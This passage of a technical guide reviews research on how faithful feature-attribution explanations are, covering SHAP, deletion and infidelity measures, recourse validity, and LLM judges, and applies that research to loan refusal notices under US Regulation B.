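Sampling is a third cause of disagreement and one reason for the tolerance in the rank scores. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) measured its effect on ten short texts. SHAP rankings from 128 subsets of words had an average correlation of 0.63 to 0.67 with rankings from 1,024 subsets. For rankings from 512 subsets, the average was 0.81 to 0.84. Sampling more subsets reduces this kind of disagreement but doesn't affect the other two.

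Agreement between two methods doesn't prove the table right either. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* compared SHAP with two methods that estimate influence from how steeply the output responds to small changes. The three methods' rankings of features inside a small language model correlated at 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, but much less with the measured effects of changing those features. In a simpler linear version of the test, all three gave identical numbers because their formulas reduce to the same one. If a lender gets the same order from two methods, it learns only that choosing one over the other doesn't change the order for this applicant.

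### What attributions cannot guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim, 2024) proves a more general limit. If the model can be flexible enough, someone who knows only the attributions may do no better than random guessing at how the model would respond to a change in a feature. This applies to SHAP and any other method that is linear and whose attributions sum to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. A method is linear if, when one model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

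In an invented example, two models estimate risk only from the number of payments an applicant has missed, which is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3.

| Missed payments | Steady model | Uneven model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.30 |

For an applicant with three missed payments, both models give an attribution of 0.48 − 0.30, or +0.18. The sentence "your missed payments raised the risk" matches both tables. Most readers would conclude that two missed payments would have led to a lower estimate. That is true of the steady model, but the uneven model would have given a higher estimate, 0.60. The attribution doesn't show this difference because it depends only on the average and this applicant's estimate.

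The theorems describe what can happen, but not how often it does. If the lender built its model so that more missed payments can never lower the predicted risk, it has already ruled out the uneven model. As a practical alternative, Bilodeau and colleagues also suggest stating the question precisely and running the model on changed inputs, as in the comprehension test.

### Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness

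*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares three well-known numerical measures based on this approach. In the definitions below, *s(x)* is the model's score on the input *x*, *φ* denotes the attributions, and *R* is the set of features that an explanation names as important.

Infidelity tests whether the attributions predict how the score changes. The tester subtracts a random change *I* from the input, compares the predicted drop in the score with the actual one, and averages the squared gap:

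$$\text{Infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\right)^2\right]$$

Sufficiency tests whether the named features are enough for the prediction by removing everything else. Comprehensiveness tests whether the prediction depends on them by removing the named features and keeping the rest:

$$\text{Sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x_{\text{only } R}) \qquad \text{Comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x_{\text{without } R})$$

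A good explanation has low infidelity and high comprehensiveness. Its sufficiency should also be low, despite the name, because a low value means the score barely fell when only the named features remained.

Shanklin and colleagues construct a case in which each measure prefers a different explanation. The model has four features and gives a probability of 1.00 when all are present. Removing them one at a time lowers the probability by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. Three explanations assign different attributions, and each names its two highest features as the reasons. (The table converts the paper's scores to probabilities.)

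| Attributions of features 1 to 4 | Named features | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 2 and 3 | 0.064 | **0.65** | 0.75 |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | **0.95** |

The first explanation exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature. But if only features 1 and 2 remain, the model's probability falls to 0.05, so those two are far from enough. The third explanation names two features that matter little individually, but removing both takes away nearly all of the probability. The measures disagree only because the features work in combination, even though adding a feature never lowers the model's score.

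Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can't distinguish loan texts A and B unless the tester removes only the main reason, because both texts name the same features. A text also scores worse on both measures if it mentions savings, which lowered the estimated risk. If removing a feature means resetting it to the reference applicant's value, and the effects add up, removing all four features in text A lowers the estimate by 0.28, while removing the three other than savings lowers it by 0.35. Leaving savings out of the text would therefore improve its comprehensiveness, and would also improve its sufficiency from 0.04 to −0.03. A designer should use these measures only for the reasons that raised the risk, and separately test the factors that lowered it.

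### Three choices behind every measure

According to Shanklin and colleagues, each measure involves three choices: which changed inputs to compare with the original, which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results into one number. They rewrite eight published measures this way without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Five of the eight are below.

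| Measure | Changed inputs | Favourable response | How results combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes to the features | The score changes by the amount the attributions predict | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced | The score drops more when the set has a larger total attribution | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Named features removed | The score drops | One comparison |
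| Sufficiency | Only the named features kept | The score stays high | One comparison |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features | Small changes to everything except the top features | The score stays the same | Average |

The three choices also suggest why the eight measures disagree. All of them judge an explanation by the model's own output, but they test different claims. For example, a list of two features could mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. The general requirement of faithfulness doesn't specify which, so someone has to decide for each use. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the disagreement is not caused by measurement error or by rival ideas of what faithfulness is. Better measurement therefore wouldn't remove it, and researchers don't have to decide which idea of faithfulness is correct.

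This is convincing for bare lists and tables. A written explanation can do better because it can specify the claim being made, so the lender can choose a test that fits that claim.

| Sentence about the loan | Test | Result that supports the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| "Your missed payments added about 18 percentage points." | Reset the missed payments to the reference value | The estimate falls by about 18 points |
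| "The high estimate depended on your missed payments and debts." | Reset both | The estimate falls a long way |
| "Your missed payments and debts were enough for a high estimate." | Reset everything else | The estimate stays high |

The statement "The main reason is that you have missed three payments" doesn't clearly match any of these tests, and the framework doesn't define "main reason", so the lender has to decide what it means by the phrase. When Shanklin and colleagues apply the framework to American credit notices, the setting justifies some choices and leaves others open. The framework also covers only tests that change the input to a fixed model, not those that retrain the model without a feature.

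### Planting a reason

Researchers can also create cases in which they know what the reason should be. Delaunay did this with small language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of options instead of writing an answer. The models classified 300 artificial notes about emergency patients by urgency. Each note contained one or two sentences with a clinical warning sign, such as very low blood pressure, and two neutral sentences. A third of the notes also had an alarming but irrelevant sentence, such as one about a worried family.

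Attribution methods then ranked the words by importance. If the planted clinical sentences had 20 words, Delaunay measured what share of the top 20 words came from those sentences. The average was 48% to 49% for SHAP, 50% to 52% for LIME and 55% to 56% for a simple method that deletes one word at a time. A random ranking scored about 33%. Words from the irrelevant sentence made up 12% to 19% of the top words, against about 25% by chance.

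These figures are hard to interpret, because a planted sentence shows what should have mattered to the model, but the model may have relied on something else. The figures come from the smallest model, which chose the right level of urgency for only 64% of the notes. Delaunay counted only correct answers, but a model can reach a correct answer for the wrong reason. Even a perfect method would score below 100%, because a sentence such as "The patient has been seizing continuously for over five minutes" contains several words that no good explanation would rank highly.

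A second test avoids most of these problems. Delaunay instructed the models to treat a routine case as an emergency if the note contained a code word, such as "velvet", that they had no earlier reason to connect with emergencies. When there was only one code word, removing it lowered the probability of an emergency from about 0.98 to below 0.01, so the word caused the answer. The table shows how many code words each method ranked at the top.

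| Rule | Deleting one word at a time | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Either of two | 71% | 89% | 100% |
| Any of three | 64% | 57% | 100% |
| Both of two | 100% | 98% | 100% |

Deleting one word at a time fails when either of two words can trigger the rule, because the remaining word keeps the probability almost unchanged. SHAP also tries subsets in which both words are missing, so it finds both. This is good evidence for SHAP over the simpler methods when reasons are redundant. However, each row covers only 22 to 28 tests, and Delaunay included only cases where the model had followed the rule, which the smallest model did about a third of the time. Rules that a model has learned from thousands of loans are also unlikely to be this clear-cut.

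Despite its perfect scores, SHAP also can't show whether either of two code words is enough or the rule requires both, because it gives the words equal credit in each case. A text stating that both words contributed equally would match the table either way, but the reader couldn't tell whether removing one word would change the model's answer. Delaunay used an extension of SHAP to calculate separately how pairs of words act together, and the results identified the right kind of rule in 82% to 100% of the two-word cases. A lender that wants its texts to state whether two reasons work together needs a calculation like this, because the ordinary table doesn't include that information.

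The lender can also test its procedure on a model whose reasons are known. It can invent applicants whose repayment follows a set rule, train a model on them, check that the model has learned the rule, and then produce attributions and written explanations in the usual way. If these don't match the rule, the procedure has a fault. A match would show that the procedure works for that model, but the real one may be harder to explain.

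### Known edits to internal features

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* applied a similar idea to features inside GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. These features are patterns of internal activity that often correspond to something recognisable in the text. The researchers made 100 pairs of sentences that differed by one known edit, which either added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence or deleted the only word that expressed an opinion. They then tested whether the attribution methods gave higher scores to features whose activity had changed than to other features.

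The result is an AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen changed feature scores higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5. The methods reached 0.792 for added clauses but only 0.520 for deleted words, probably because a feature tied to a deleted word is no longer active in the remaining sentence, which leaves little to detect.

Some edits may not have had the intended effect, since the model's output moved in the expected direction in only 70% of the pairs with an added clause and 77% of those with a deleted word. The design of the test could also have determined the result. If the researchers had used the original sentence as SHAP's baseline, SHAP's scores would have followed the changes in activity almost automatically. If they had compared the changed features with the ones SHAP ranks highest overall, SHAP would have been bound to do badly. They avoided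 both problems by using a standard baseline and choosing the comparison features at random.

In the lender's table, an absence such as "no missed payments" has its own row, so SHAP may handle it better than it would a deleted word. The lender should still test absences separately, because a good average over the facts that are present could hide poor results for absences.

### Deleting what the explanation names

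Deletion tests can be used without planting known reasons in the model. The tester removes whatever the explanation calls important and checks how much the prediction changes. *From Scoring to Explanations* (Bueno, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) used this test to compare SHAP with reasons chosen by language models. The task was to rate the quality of a teacher's feedback from 1 to 7, using transcripts of mathematics lessons.

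The researchers used two kinds of scorer. Eight were older language models trained on rated transcripts, for which the researchers used SHAP to rank the sentences by their influence on the score. The other nine were newer models, which were given separate prompts for a score and for the ten most influential sentences. The researchers deleted the top ten sentences one by one and had the same model rescore the transcript after each deletion. For six of the models, they also deleted random sentences of similar length.

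| Scorer | Who chose the sentences | Average change per deletion | Random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | SHAP | 0.033 | 0.008 |
| ALBERT base | SHAP | 0.022 | 0.008 |
| DeBERTaV3 large | SHAP | 0.005 | −0.006 |
| Qwen3 235B | The model itself | 0.039 | −0.004 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | The model itself | 0.017 | −0.008 |
| Mistral Small | The model itself | 0.003 | 0.002 |

Over all the models tested, the mean change was 0.018 for SHAP's sentences and 0.017 for those the language models chose themselves. These averages don't support Bueno and colleagues' conclusion that SHAP is substantially more faithful than the models' own choices. The better evidence comes from tests that deleted each selection from the input to the same trained scorer, where deleting SHAP's sentences changed the score much more. But SHAP's ranking was calculated from that scorer, while the language models were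 asked about the transcript without access to the scorer.

All the effects were small. Deleting ten sentences moved BERT large's score by a third of a point on the seven-point scale, or 0.033 per sentence. The averages also keep the sign of each change, so increases and decreases can cancel out. Even the best trained scorer was off by 0.96 points on average, the same error as giving every lesson the median rating, so the trained scorers were hardly worth explaining. A deletion test also has little to measure if a model's scores barely vary.

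Deletion can also disrupt the model's prediction, since a conversation with missing sentences may no longer make sense. The result also depends on how the tester removes words. In one of Delaunay's tasks, deleting SHAP's top words lowered the model's probability by 0.66 on average, while deleting random words lowered it by 0.20. Replacing the words with a placeholder instead lowered it by 0.58 and 0.30, respectively. The placeholder apparently affected the prediction even where the word didn't matter, which made good rankings harder to distinguish from random ones.

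The lender can't leave a cell in the loan table empty, so "deleting" savings means entering some other amount. If it enters the median and the applicant's savings already equal the median, the prediction won't change, however much the model relies on savings. The lender should try several replacement values and always compare the results with those from replacing randomly chosen features.

### Predicting the model's behaviour from the text

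If an explanation describes a model well, its reader should be able to predict what the model will do in new cases. The last question in the comprehension test described earlier used this idea to check the reader's understanding, but it can also test the explanation, as Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) show in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*. They explained three programs that play the same survival game with different aims: one looks for diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters.

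For each of 41 questions about a program's behaviour, a language model read the explanation and made five predictions. Each prediction specified a change to the game and the action the program would then take. The researchers made the change and ran the program to see whether the prediction was right, so the language model didn't judge its own predictions.

| How the explanation was produced | Correct predictions | Fluency |
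|---|---|---|
| Language model with no access to explanation tools | 14% | 0.99 |
| Raw output of the explanation tools | 20% | 0.26 |
| Language model using the tools | 17% | 0.99 |
| The same, after reviewing its own draft | 18% | 0.96 |
| The same, after testing its claims on the program | 46% | 0.97 |

In the last row, the writer broke its draft into claims, tested the doubtful ones by changing the game and observing what the program did, and removed or rewrote any that failed. The gain probably came from these tests rather than the extra rewriting, since a general review of the draft made almost no difference. Fluency scores were close to the maximum for every text a language model wrote, so they could not be used to tell which explanations were accurate.

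The 46% is not the share of true statements in an explanation. The predictions came from each explanation's own claims, so an explanation that made a few simple claims was tested on easier predictions. The best method may also have had an advantage because its writer had already observed the program in changed situations and could describe what it saw. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison in which another writer ran the program equally often without targeting particular claims. They also didn't test whether people could make better predictions from the explanations.

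On tabular data, readers can often predict a model's behavior from explanations that were never tested on it, which is a warning for lenders. On three datasets about diabetes, credit and reoffending, readers had to predict whether a change would raise or lower the model's estimate, so guessing would be right half the time. They were right 74% of the time with explanations from a language model that had no access to the explanation tools, and 70% of the time with explanations tested on the model. General knowledge was enough to guess that high blood sugar raises the predicted risk of diabetes. When the researchers removed the most important feature and retrained each model, accuracy with the tested explanations was 71%. Accuracy with the others fell to 60% in the paper's results table, but the text gives 68%.

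A lender can avoid some of these problems by asking the same questions about every text and, as in the comprehension test, including a group that reads no explanation. A good question would distinguish text A from text B without relying on an attribution table. One example is "Which would lower the estimate more, having no missed payments or halving the debts?" In the simple additive model, the first lowers it by 18 percentage points and the second by 12, so text A would lead most readers to the right answer and text B to the wrong one. But if the second option were cutting debts to 10% of income, it would lower the estimate by 19 points, and text B would be the better guide. The lender therefore has to choose changes that matter to applicants before it knows which text those changes favour.

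### Explanations written without an attribution table

Some systems ask a language model for reasons without giving it any attributions. In *Beyond Ranking Accuracy*, Cao, Dombe and colleagues (2026) describe such a system for recommending groceries that a customer has bought before. The language model receives 28 facts about the customer and the product, such as how recently and how often the customer bought it. It returns a score for how likely another purchase is, the names of exactly three facts, and a short explanation. It does not receive the scores or attributions of the models that Cao and colleagues trained to rank the products.

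They calculated attributions for these ranking models too, but used them for comparison, not as the right answer. If the language model's explanation cites recency and SHAP ranks frequency first, the explanation may still be right about the language model's own score or about what predicts the next purchase. The same applies to the lesson transcripts, where the ten sentences chosen by SHAP and the ten chosen by a language model typically had only one or two in common, but concerned the scores of different models.

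To test the cited facts, Cao and colleagues replace the three values with typical ones from the training data, have two ranking models score the products again, and measure how much worse the rankings predict what customers buy. A larger drop in accuracy means the facts carried more useful information. The results depended on the dataset, and the language model's choices did not consistently match the attribution methods. Some changes to its instructions led it to cite more useful facts without improving its own rankings. The tests used 100 customers per dataset because language models were expensive to run.

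This test shows whether a fact helps predict purchases, not whether a particular model used it. Cao and colleagues say it doesn't measure causal relevance or complete faithfulness. Savings might predict repayment well even if the lender's model ignored them, and an explanation that cited them would then give a false account of the 62% estimate.

A rubric for texts like these should first ask scorers to identify what the text claims to explain. If it says only that customers who buy milk every week usually need more after seven days, scorers can check it against purchase records, and sign agreement and rank agreement don't apply. If it says why a particular model gave its score, the lender has to test that claim by changing the inputs and running that model. A mismatch with SHAP is a good reason to run the test, but not enough to fail the text. For both kinds of claim, scorers can check stated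 values such as "You bought this in four of your last six orders."

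## When correct reasons are not enough

Text A gives the right facts in the right order and in plain words. If the lender refuses the loan, though, the applicant will probably want to know what would have to change for the lender to approve it, and none of the criteria so far covers that. Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 35%. Suppose also that its model is the simple additive one from the comparison of attribution methods, with 6 percentage points for each missed payment and half a point for each percentage point of debt. (The limit and the estimates below are invented, like the rest of the example.)

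| Change to the application | Estimated risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | Refusal |
| Debts fall to 26% of income | 51% | Refusal |
| No missed payments | 44% | Refusal |
| No debts | 38% | Refusal |
| No missed payments and debts of 26% | 33% | Approval |

Text A is correct that the missed payments are the main reason for the refusal, but it omits that the applicant's debts must also fall. An applicant who only waits until the missed payments no longer count will be refused again.

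### What a refusal notice must contain

In the United States, a lender that rejects a credit application must explain why in an adverse action notice. The 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act created this duty, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) Regulation B sets out the details. According to CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the lender must send the notice within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The notice must either state specific reasons, including the principal ones, or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

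The official interpretation, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, is stricter than the rubric on some points and looser on others.

| Question | Notice rules | Rubric so far |
|---|---|---|
| Must the reasons be ones the model used? | Yes, only factors it actually scored | Yes, only features in the table |
| Must the text give the direction? | No; "length of residence" is enough | A wrong direction fails; a missing one counts as incomplete |
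| Must the order be right? | Not mentioned | Yes |
| How many reasons? | No fixed number, but more than four are unlikely to help | Enough for the minimum coverage |
| May the text leave out a principal reason? | No | Not if a smaller one takes its place |
| Must the text say what to change? | Not mentioned | Not yet |

A bare list such as "debt, missed payments, time in current job, age of oldest account" might therefore be an acceptable notice, although it could not be scored for sign agreement because it doesn't say whether each factor raised or lowered the prediction.

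The interpretation requires a lender to give the actual reason, not a more plausible substitute, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with creditworthiness. Its example is "age of automobile". ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) discusses a bank that refused a mortgage to a non-permanent resident with a good, steady income because it couldn't determine whether the income would continue. "Insufficient income" would be inaccurate because the applicant's current income was sufficient. The journal recommends wording such as "unable to determine continuation or stability of income".

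These rules still apply after some recent changes. In a 2023 circular, the CFPB told lenders that use AI not to rely on the checklist in its sample forms when the listed reasons were inaccurate or not specific. It withdrew that circular in 2025, but the regulation and its interpretation still require specific and accurate reasons. The CFPB also amended Regulation B, effective July 21, 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, the amendments concern disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes. Shanklin and colleagues confirm that the notice requirements stayed in place.

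They also describe two purposes behind the notices. One is to discourage discrimination by making lenders state the basis of their decisions, which requires little more than faithful reasons. The other is to show applicants where they fell short, so that they can correct an error or improve their application. A single accurate reason can help with errors. An applicant who reads "three missed payments" but remembers only one has something to dispute. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that a Colorado law will go further from January 1, 2027, requiring banks to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them and offer a way to correct it. Improving an application is harder, because the applicant needs to know which changes would be enough.

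### Choosing reasons by attribution

Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo, an American bank, proposed for choosing the reasons in a notice. The bank later filed a patent application for it.

The procedure first groups related features into factors that a customer would recognise, such as credit history. It then calculates each factor's contribution with the same averaging as SHAP, but starts from one reference profile that the model would approve. The notice lists the factors with the largest contributions.

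The legal setting gives some support for using a reference close to the approval limit. A refusal notice explains why the lender didn't approve the application, so the relevant comparison is with someone who just qualified. The procedure allows this, but the bank's researchers illustrate it with a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every predictor. The choice of reference can change which reason comes first, as it did in the two attribution tables for the loan.

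Shanklin and colleagues point out that one of the two methods in the official interpretation compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The other method, which the interpretation also accepts, compares the applicant with everyone who applied. The case for a reference near the passing score therefore rests more on the notice's educational purpose than on the wording of the rules.

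How to treat factors that work together remains open. In an example from the paper, a short credit history and high use of available credit raise the score by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5, each independently. (The score is the log-odds of default, a rescaled probability.)

| Factor | Contribution | Fall in score if only this factor improves |
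|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. If the applicant were over the limit by 3.5, correcting the credit use would reverse the refusal, but correcting either of the named reasons alone would not. And if the credit use had been reported incorrectly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

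Ranking factors by what each would achieve alone doesn't solve the problem. If the 4-point penalty instead applies when *either* factor is bad, changing only one has no effect, as in the test where either of two code words was enough. This ranking might therefore leave the penalty out of the notice. The attribution method still gives each factor 2 points, but an applicant who acts on only one gains nothing. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the notice's purposes give reason to question the bank's ranking but don't supply a replacement. They leave the procedure's other choices for later work.

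### A true reason and a second refusal

The either-or case is common in public benefits, where several rules can each disqualify a person. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives an example based on the American rules for public housing. A family has assets of more than $100,000 and owns a home it could live in, and each fact bars admission on its own. Gemma-4-12B, a small language model from Google, received the rules and the application. It explained that the family's assets exceeded the limit and cited the right regulation. If the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, the home will still disqualify it.

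Arunkumar calls the missing property recourse validity. Let *x* be the refused request and *D* the decision system. Let Δ be the facts that an explanation *e* cites as reasons, leaving out any that define what the person is asking for. Then

$$\mathrm{RV}(e) = 1 \iff D(y) = \text{approve for some } y \text{ that differs from } x \text{ only in } \Delta$$

The exclusion matters because asking for something else isn't a remedy. In the loan case, it would rule out the advice to borrow less.

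A reason here is a smallest set of facts that guarantees a refusal whatever the other facts are. An explanation is recourse-valid exactly when it cites at least one changeable fact from every reason. If it misses a reason entirely, that reason still holds however the person changes the cited facts. Conversely, if no change to the cited facts helps, the remaining facts are enough for a refusal, so they contain a reason that the explanation missed.

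For the housing family, the two reasons have no fact in common, so an explanation has to cite both. One reason can be enough when all the reasons share a fact. For example, in a set of access rules modelled on the code-sharing site GitHub, every reason involved the requester's role, and changing the role removed them all.

### How often explanations leave people stuck

Arunkumar tested 20 language models on seven rule systems. Four control access to documents, code or computing resources, and three decide eligibility for food assistance, public housing and student aid. In six of the seven, when two or more reasons applied, no single correct reason gave recourse in at least 95% of refusals. (These percentages treat every possible combination of facts as equally likely, so they don't describe real applicants.)

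Given various prompts, the language models wrote 141,750 explanations of 420 refusals. Another language model extracted the facts each explanation cited, and a program then calculated recourse validity from the rules. The author labelled 200 explanations by hand and agreed with this procedure on 95% of them. More than one human labeller would have been better, but an error rate that low can't account for the differences below.

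| Independent reasons | Small open models | Small open models, told to name every rule | Open models with reasoning on | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 4 or more | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

The figures are the share of explanations that were recourse-valid. The five frontier models, which include Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, did well until four reasons applied. Even the smallest change that would reverse the refusal then involved 4.5 facts on average. A notice limited to four reasons can't always cover that many, so the CFPB's advice about length can conflict with the applicant's need to know every obstacle. The interpretation doesn't forbid a longer list, and a short notice can at least include a line saying that further reasons apply.

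Adding one sentence that asked for every rule that caused the refusal raised the scores of all 14 open models that had room to improve, by 0.14 to 0.61. Asking what the person would need to change made almost no difference on the three models Arunkumar tested this way. Supplying the complete list of reasons worked best, with an average score of 0.95. Similarly, a lender can use code to work out what would change the decision and give the result to the writer.

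### Asking a judge the right question

Checks of correctness couldn't detect these failures. One check tested whether an explanation named a reason that the system had recorded. When several reasons applied, it separated recourse-valid explanations from the rest with an AUROC of 0.49, where guessing gives 0.5. When only one reason applied, the AUROC for the small open models was 0.93. The check was sound, but when several reasons applied, it didn't show whether acting on the explanation would spare the applicant another refusal. Of the 17,859 explanations of multi-reason refusals that stated at least one true reason in full, 37% would have left the applicant with another refusal.

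Arunkumar then gave three LLM judges the rules, the case and an explanation, and asked them to rate three things from 1 to 5: whether the reasons were true, whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts named as reasons, and the explanation's overall quality. The table shows how well each rating identified the recourse-valid explanations.

| Judge | Rated 4 or 5 for true reasons | AUROC, true reasons | AUROC, acting on them | AUROC, quality |
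|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

Many of the high ratings for truth were fair, because most explanations named a real reason. But the judges were also lenient, since they gave nearly the same ratings to explanations that named a recorded reason and those that did not.

Changing the question turned GPT-6 Luna from a poor detector into one that nearly matched the exact calculation. The new question helped Qwen3.8-27B much less, and without the exact answers there would have been no way to know which judge to trust. The quality ratings were surprisingly accurate, partly because of the question asked before them. When GPT-6 Luna rated quality in a separate prompt, its AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.89, while its answers about acting on the reasons stayed as accurate as before. Rubric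 designers should ask about the outcome explicitly, rather than rely on a general item about helpfulness to cover it.

### Why valid recourse may still be poor advice

Recourse validity is a generous standard because an explanation passes if any change to the facts it cites would work, even one it never suggests. Arunkumar extracted the specific changes that explanations proposed and ran the rules on them. When three small models had to say what the person should change, 25% to 34% of their explanations were recourse-valid, but following the advice as written succeeded in only 17% to 21% of cases. Nobody checked this second extraction by hand, so the exact gap is uncertain.

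The standard also doesn't test whether an explanation gets the direction of each fact's effect right. Text C cites the same four facts as text A and is equally recourse-valid, although it would lead the applicant to think that savings count against them. A test of recourse therefore can't replace the faithfulness checks.

In the three benefit systems, when several reasons applied, 45% to 86% of the possible refusals had no remedy because they involved facts the person could not change, such as citizenship or a past conviction. An honest explanation would include this, but Arunkumar did not measure whether the language models' explanations did.

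### What carries over to attribution-based texts

The same problem arises in lending, but usually in a different form. In the benefit systems, any one reason is enough for a refusal, whereas in the additive loan model the reasons add up, and the others are still enough for a refusal after the largest is removed. Many lenders also combine a model with fixed rules, such as refusing anyone who has declared bankruptcy. The housing case then applies directly, because the model's attribution table omits the fixed rule, and improving every feature in the table won't reverse the refusal. Under the official interpretation, a lender that refuses someone because of such a rule must disclose the specific factor.

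A program can list the exact reasons under Arunkumar's housing rules because they allow only 2,304 combinations of facts, few enough to examine them all. A credit model with amounts in euros has far too many combinations for this, and its attributions can't replace the list, as we saw with the two models of missed payments that had the same +0.18. A judge who sees only the attribution table can't work out what the model would do, however well the question is worded. GPT-6 Luna could work it out because it had the complete rules.

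The lender can still test any suggestion exactly by changing the application and running the model along with the fixed rules. Showing that nothing would help is much harder, unless the model has a simple form like the additive one. The changed application also has to be realistic. If the applicant uses the 9,000 euros of savings to pay off debts, the lender should reduce both the debts and the savings before running the model, because the savings had been lowering the risk.

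### A criterion for action

The criterion below is for explanations sent to someone who was refused and can apply again. A program should do the scoring, since the evidence comes from running the decision system. The examples use the additive loan model and assume that it eventually stops counting old missed payments.

| Score | Anchor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The text suggests a change that the reader can make and that leads to approval, or correctly says that the available changes would not be enough | Text A plus "Even with no debts, you would be above our limit while your three missed payments count." |
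| 1 | The text suggests no change, but some possible change to the facts it names would lead to approval | Text A |
| 0 | The text suggests a change that leaves the refusal in place, or no change to the facts it names would be enough and it doesn't say so | Text A plus "If you reduce your debts to 26% of your income, you will qualify." |

An explanation that gives false advice should fail, because the advice misstates how the decision system works and may cost the applicant money. An explanation that gives no advice should only lose points. Even tested advice should be worded as applying to the current model ("under our present rules, you would qualify"), since the lender may replace the model before the applicant returns.

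The writer should also list all the reasons first, then put any advice in a separate paragraph. Otherwise, a writer who wants a high score for action might list only the facts an applicant can change and leave out the missed payments. That list would be more practical but would give a false account of the decision, and in an American notice it would omit a principal reason.

A rubric should omit this criterion when the reader has no decision to reverse. An auditor checking whether the model relied on improper factors needs the actual reasons, and a correct account shouldn't lose marks because it doesn't tell the applicant how to get a different decision. The criterion also doesn't apply to explanations for people whose applications succeeded. Access control is a harder case because a complete list of what blocked a request could also help an attacker, so the system's owner may decide to reveal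 less. A lender that can't run the model on changed applications can't score this criterion and should tell its writers not to give advice.
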